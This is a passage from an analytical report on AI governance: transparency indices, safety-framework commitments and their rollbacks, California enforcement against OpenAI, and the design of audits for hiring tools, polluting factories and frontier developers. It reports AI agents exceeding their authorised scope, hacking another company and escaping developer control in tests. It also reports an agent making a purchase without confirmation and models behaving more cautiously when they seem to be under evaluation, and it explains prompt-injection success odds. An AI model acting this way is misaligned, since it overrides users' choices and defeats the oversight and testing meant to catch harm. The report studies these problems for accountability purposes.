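*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the index had added companies and changed its indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after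 release. The lack of information about these effects matters most for safety, because that information would include any evidence of harm.

Developers publish even less safety information about agents, which can do damage directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with their developers. For 25 of them, developers had disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 the index found no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour rather than that of the underlying model.

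Gradings of frontier safety frameworks assess what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such thresholds, it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

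In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against eight commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But because the researchers could score only public behaviour, a company that guards its weights well and doesn't describe its defences, perhaps for good reason, gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected.

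All four studies measure disclosure or promises, not harm. A developer can get a high score for a dangerous model by describing it thoroughly. The gradings also cannot detect policy–practice decoupling, where a company publishes a policy but does not follow it, because the document is the same either way.

Low scores do matter for outsiders who want to check a developer's claims. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) criticised system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic for giving vague assurances about reducing risk without evidence. Its examples include a specific figure from Anthropic, which had reported that an experimental agent blocked 88% of attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A reader can use this figure, but not a general assurance of "strong protections", to calculate that an attacker with ten independent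 attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

Her other example is a promise that users could test. OpenAI had given assurances that Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before acting and blocked high-risk tasks. A user asked it to find the cheapest eggs nearby, and it reportedly bought a dozen for $31 without asking. One purchase is little evidence of how often the safeguard failed, but people could recognise it as a failure because OpenAI had published the assurance. Customers can't test the promises in a frontier safety framework this way, because those promises concern events inside a company.

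### When a promise becomes expensive

Whether a policy binds a developer can be tested only in cases where following it would harm the developer's interests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks, was published in 2023 and originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

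Anthropic mainly argued that the world would not be safer if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on. It also said that evaluations often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the stricter planned safeguards on its own. The new version replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a related clause that allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

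The argument about rivals is worth taking seriously because one developer stopping may reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. If one stops, it falls to about 7.8%, and the reduction is smaller if that company's customers and researchers move to the other four. If the company that stopped was also the most careful, the total risk might rise.

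But Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge. A commitment that lapses when a rival catches up applies only while the company can most easily keep it, and the public most needs a pledge to hold when companies are racing. KQED reports that the AI Safety Index, an assessment of nine companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

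SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. The law required the company to explain the change but didn't give anyone the power to stop it.

In a dispute that month, OpenAI left its framework's text unchanged but read it more narrowly than its critics did. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, its framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

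OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

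The allegation could be wrong, since OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along and the model may have lacked the autonomy in question. However, the company wrote the rule, explained its meaning when it released the model and then judged whether it applied. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule beforehand. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. Disclosure let outsiders detect a possible breach by reading the documents, but they could not find out whether it was one.

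The clearest case of a developer acting on its framework came later in the year. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk. On 1 September it confirmed the rating (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026) and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The framework worked as intended, because OpenAI had set a threshold in advance and withheld part of the product from the public when a model crossed it.

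It is hard to credit the framework alone, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company a few weeks earlier. After that, OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing an unrestricted model with even greater hacking ability under any policy. It had also become more cautious about uncertainty. In February it treated the lack of proof that a model was autonomous as a reason to leave safeguards off, but in August it treated the lack of proof that a model was below Critical as a reason to add them. The comparison is loose, since Critical is a more serious rating than High. Still, OpenAI probably got the category and the procedure from the framework and much of its urgency from the break-in.

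It is less clear whether OpenAI's framework drove its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports that OpenAI cancelled a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A framework deserves some credit if it is why a company runs such tests. But by then agents exceeding their instructions had become a public embarrassment. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and California was already investigating. The tests seem to have identified the problem, but OpenAI had several reasons besides its framework to act on it.

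Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview before the July hack. California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company withheld the model from the general public after the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. It did this less than two months after dropping its pledge to pause. A developer can evidently restrict a model without a strict promise to do so and before any outsider has been attacked.

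That reflects well on Anthropic's judgement in April 2026, but it weakens the case that published policies change what developers do. Hatheway (2026) concludes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public is relying on the discretion of a few executives. Better evidence that policies bind would be a company adopting a costly restriction that its framework clearly required, when it had suffered no incident and faced no outside pressure to do so. None of these cases fits that description.

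### Who enforces the promises

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so that power has had little time to produce results.

California has instead sued under older laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as a violation. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company, take profits it gained through the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

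In this case, Bonta is using OpenAI's published safety statements in a way that SB 53 did not provide for. He alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for what it tells the public about safety even where no AI law requires it to say anything. In response, companies might keep their promises or make fewer of them.

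The fines may be small. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The court could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fines.

The figure of 80 is also relevant to the claim that disclosure laws produce evidence, because it became public through an investigation that followed a hack too conspicuous to hide. If the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, most of the other incidents presumably did not either. The investigation has limits too. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

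No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that since July it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company had also promised Bonta's office directly, in October 2025, that safety would be prioritised. This was one of the concessions that led him not to oppose its corporate restructuring (MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) summarises the deal). A promise to an official who can withhold something is more likely to bind a company than a promise on a website. But "prioritised" is hard to enforce, and a year later Bonta was accusing the company of putting growth first.

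The July hack led to proposals for better rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. This would address the gap in the law that OpenAI's own incident exposed. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, saying it could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom has since signed two further bills on AI safeguards.

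Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that commits them to "robust internal controls". Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). One of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year bar on state rules in a federal proposal because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If Congress passed such a bar without the exception for stricter laws, California might be unable to lower the reporting threshold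 that the Hugging Face hack did not meet.

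## Do audits and certificates find the dangers they vouch for?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety framework, nobody outside the company could determine whether the accusation was true, because the company held the evidence. Audits are meant to address this problem by letting an outsider examine evidence the public can't see and report whether the company's claims are true. The public then has to trust the auditor, and that trust is justified only if the auditor examined the right thing, saw enough of it and had no reason to be lenient.

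### What an auditor can look at

The word "audit" covers many kinds of work. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorts AI assessments by how independent the assessor is and how broad the scope is, from an open-ended search for unknown harms to the measurement of a single number. She warns that lawmakers who use such terms loosely may end up requiring a checkbox exercise. It also matters how directly the auditor examines the harm itself, and a narrow, independent audit can still measure something far removed from it.

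Suppose an employer uses software to reject job applicants and says that a staff member reviews every rejection. An auditor could read the written policy, or confirm that the software does send its rejections to a reviewer. To find out whether the review works, she would have to include among the rejections some well-qualified applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected, and count how many the reviewer reinstated. She could also check directly whether the company is turning away qualified people, and who they are. An employer can pass the first two checks and fail the other two, because a reviewer who approves every rejection leaves the same records as a careful one.

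The two certificates that AI companies most often show their customers mostly involve shallow checks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside body certifies a company after checking that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and reviews its own performance. SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's report on how a service company protects the data it handles. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated over a period of months. A Type 2 report therefore reaches the third depth, but only for data security and related matters.

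| | What the auditor examines | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation has a system for managing AI risk and follows it | Whether any particular model is safe |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | The design of data controls on one date | Whether they work |
| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | Whether those controls operated over a period | Dangers that come from the model's own behaviour |
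| Bias audit of a hiring tool | How often the tool selects people of each race and sex | Other harms, and how a particular employer uses the tool |
| Proposed audit of a frontier developer | The company's safety claims, systems and practices | Whatever the company can keep from the auditor |

A certificate of the first three kinds can be accurate without showing a hospital whether a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the hospital bought the chatbot because of the certificate, the fault lies with the hospital or with a salesperson who encouraged it to do so. Bias audits look more promising because they measure what happens to people, and New York has required them for long enough to show how they work in practice.

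### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied legal requirement to audit AI. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

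The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, which compares the rate at which the tool selects members of that group with the rate for the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio of group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a hiring method may be discriminating. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selected women at a tenth of the rate for men would satisfy this law by publishing the ratio, although it would risk a lawsuit under other laws. Local Law 144 relies on applicants to avoid biased tools, and on embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits to make employers choose better ones.

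For that to happen, the audits have to be public and people have to find them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody can tell how many of the employers with no posted audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have commissioned an audit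 and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably hid bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have been following legal advice, because the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case that relied on the published figures could cost far more.

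Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered the 116 audits they could find and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because the earlier study counted ratios and this one counted audits. If each audit contained 30 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would include at least one. For the same reason, a single low ratio, especially for a small group, is weak evidence that a tool discriminates.

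The numbers that employers do publish are also less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate for women would be 90 out of 150, higher than the rate for men, and the ratio for women would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the omitted applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

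Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from many companies that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, and some audits relied on applicant scores from a random-number generator. Random scores should be roughly equal for every group however the tool treats real people, so these audits could hardly have found bias. They count as theatre, rather than just failure, by the standard used for sandboxes and other barriers.

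A yearly audit can also rely on older data than its date suggests. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023. They could find only 13, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the same period as the previous year's audit.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that audit rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A strict auditor and a lenient one can therefore both comply.

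### Who checked the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and could have caught some of these problems. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about such tools in that period.

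The low count of two complaints in two years may partly reflect a faulty hotline. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits. Even with a working hotline, rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone that its audit was faulty.

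The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They seem to have found these by reading more thoroughly, without special access. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing.

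The department declined to investigate all 17 potential breaches fully, and nobody has established how many were real. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it refused included looking for violations that nobody had complained about and researching why it received so few complaints. The Comptroller found that the department may investigate on its own initiative but rarely does, whereas Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

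Whether the law has reduced discrimination is still unknown, but it has changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes companies becoming more reluctant to use the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That could help applicants or hurt them, because human recruiters discriminate too and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human decisions. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, though it would have been more useful before the audits began.

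### When the client pays

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That may be because the auditor is lenient, or because its clients don't publish failures.

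The same arrangement could soon extend to the most powerful AI models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes that the government set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar scheme. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed this model, with the Attorney General choosing the private organisations.

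Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would repeat the history of the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate their safety. An agency that refused to give the top rating immediately lost the business to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any punishment for bad ratings was years away and unlikely to put them out of business. Scholl expects AI verifiers to face the same incentives, and therefore to do the minimum the standards demand and compete on speed and price.

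He also explains why customers might not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property. But a company that buys an AI system may be happy with a lax verifier, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

Supporters of licensed verifiers answer part of this by arguing that leniency would be risky, because a verifier whose clients fell short of the government's standards could lose its licence and all its income. They also expect competition to improve the science of measuring safety, since a verifier with a quicker or more accurate test would attract clients. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could penalise a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl notes that Fathom's version leaves out this power, so a verifier's only real way to discipline a developer would be to drop it and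 lose the revenue.

The threat of losing a licence seems too weak by itself. It would deter a verifier only if the government noticed bad work fairly soon, and poor work might not lead to a serious AI accident for years. But Scholl's case rests on one analogy and a plausible account of incentives, and neither shows how large the effect would be. The best evidence of its size comes from factories in India.

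### The Gujarat experiment

In the state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it.

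Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the measurement sites and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'. The other factories stayed under the old system, and the engineers re-checked a sample of them too.

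Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Reported readings clustered just below the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

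| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | Random |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the factory | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution | (baseline for comparison) | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The last row matters most because it concerns the harm itself, which few studies of any kind of audit measure. The factories polluted 28% less, according to the summary, once the regulator began to receive honest reports. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest factories and was much greater for water pollution than for air pollution.

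The results support Scholl on the main point. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories that weren't paying them, so the difference was not due to a few dishonest firms. Auditors reported what their clients wanted even though Gujarat had the usual safeguards and they were, in effect, licensed verifiers. They needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose the certificate for inaccurate reports.

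Scholl is less convincing when he dismisses random assignment because it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The experiment suggests that accurate reporting doesn't depend on competing for clients, provided that somebody re-checks the work and pays for accuracy. But it doesn't show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks were all introduced together. There is only non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. A government that copied the random assignment but skipped the re-checks might improve reporting much less.

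Gujarat's state government adopted the new system in January 2015, but there are two larger obstacles to copying it for AI. First, the engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks, while nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Second, the regulator could punish what the audits revealed. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories, at least temporarily. A truthful report about an AI developer would achieve less if no official could act on it.

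### Auditing the developers of frontier models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest proposal for auditing AI developers. Outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify the developers' safety claims and assess their practices. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one released product can miss both.

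The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. An audit at the fourth level would rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and concede that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. So for now, even the best audit would have to assume some honesty by the company.

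There is some evidence that outside testing finds real problems. The British and American government institutes that test models before release have identified safety issues that the developers then fixed. But developers don't pay these institutes, so their success doesn't show that auditors paid by developers would do as well. Several of the proposal's many co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, and would benefit if more companies had to commission assessments.

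On the points that went wrong in New York and Gujarat, the proposal compares as follows.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Gujarat's new system | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | Chance | Left open, but with standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays | The employer | A central fund | Left open, with a call to explore alternatives to payment by the company |
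| Who checks the auditor | The city, mainly after complaints | Independent engineers, at random | A new "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation |
| How often | Yearly | Three visits a year | Periodic reviews, reviews after major changes, and constant automated monitoring |

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues is weakest on auditors' conflicts of interest, the issue on which the Gujarat evidence is strongest. It would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited, or before auditing a company they had worked for. These are sensible rules, but Gujarat had rules for its auditors too, and their reports improved only after changes to how the auditors were paid and checked.

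Legislators have so far asked for less. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. That would be a start on an "auditor of auditors", though a register alone doesn't detect bad work. The White House accord of September 2026 includes an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary and industry-led audits can do harm because they lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They want a permanent independent board to keep the standards up to date, like those in accounting and aviation.

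In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This would help with the limited access that usually weakens independent audits. Bogen notes that the assessors with the fewest ties to a company are the freest to criticise it but often the least able to see its systems.

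Placing evaluators inside the company might weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators who had a desk at the company and went for drinks with its staff would find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both points seem right, but they conflict. Rotating the evaluators might help, though it would remove those who had just learned how the company works. Anthropic would also keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. The company would presumably decide what counts as sensitive, so readers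 would have to trust its judgement about passages they couldn't see.

Even a well-informed and honest audit goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes the model or the software around it, and that a finding should lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. ISO and SOC 2 certificates don't lapse automatically when the model changes. An audit can also become outdated when the model stays the same but people use it in a new way. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined several copies of a text-writing model into an agent that could pursue multi-step plans. No internal audit of the model had tested for that, because people assumed that software that only produced text couldn't do it.

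The model may also behave differently during an audit. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but they would make a model look better in a test. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

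Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking, much as the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced. Steinhardt objects that examining random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. To meet both concerns, an auditor would have to sample ordinary use and search for dangers it hasn't yet produced, and would need people qualified to do each. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody on it can judge that role's work.

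## Do compliance measures reduce accidents?

Factories can count injuries before and after a new safety rule, and hospitals can count deaths. Researchers studying AI safeguards have mostly used less direct measures, such as how many policies and audits were published or whether people remembered labels. Of the AI measures discussed so far, only Claude Code's automatic check had figures on harmful actions in real use, and Anthropic did not randomly assign users to it.

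Kroll and colleagues explain that tests of a model can't replace a count of accidents, because an accident can happen even when every part of a system meets its specification. The danger lies in how the parts work together. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The 737 version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

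### Why company surveys can't settle it

One way to look for an effect is to ask AI companies which governance measures they have and how many incidents they've had. Companies with more measures might report fewer incidents because the measures work, or only because the same manager usually answers both questions and has reason to look good on both.

Companies that adopt more measures may also differ in other ways, such as having better engineers or less dangerous products, so comparing companies' accident rates can be misleading. For example, Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on computer security training had fewer incidents. But when Ho and colleagues tested one common kind of training in a randomised trial, described below, they found very little benefit.

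Better detection distorts the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year but notices and records only 20. It then introduces monitoring and reporting rules that prevent 20 incidents and let staff notice half of the remaining 80. The company now records 40 incidents, twice as many as before, although it has become safer. Its records would have looked worse if staff had noticed anything over 25% of those 80 incidents. A larger survey wouldn't remove any of these biases, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to correct for them.

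Studies of disasters have a different weakness. They can show how a safeguard failed, but not whether it usually helps, because they leave out organisations where nothing went wrong. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024), in *Navigating AI Compliance*, drew lessons for AI from eleven cases in other industries, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. They concluded that the cases showed a crucial need for outside verification, among other measures. Suppose nine of the eleven organisations had lacked it. That would be little evidence that it prevents disasters if 80% of organisations that never had one lacked it too.

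Other fields have better evidence on whether compliance measures reduce accidents, partly because they have reliable counts of harm and partly because the recipients of a safety measure were occasionally chosen by lottery.

### Workplace inspections

California's safety inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen, using data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

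The word "randomized" in the title slightly overstates the study's design. The researchers didn't have the full list from which the inspectors had drawn, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

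Injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, which inspected firms could have discouraged to improve their records, but the costs suggest they didn't. Minor injuries would be the easiest to hide, so hiding injuries would raise the average cost of the remaining claims. If injuries fell by 9.5% and their total cost by 26%, the average claim instead became about 18% cheaper (0.74 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.82).

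In a larger study, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. The sample was 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research. Those that OSHA chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive".

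The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen and also visited 24% of those it had not chosen within the next three years. A crude correction for both gives about 5% (3 ÷ (0.80 − 0.24)). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected to prevent the most.

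Inspections look worthwhile even on the lower estimates. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and, on Arnold Ventures' more cautious figures, prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. That excludes whatever employers spent on fixing problems.

### The surgical checklist

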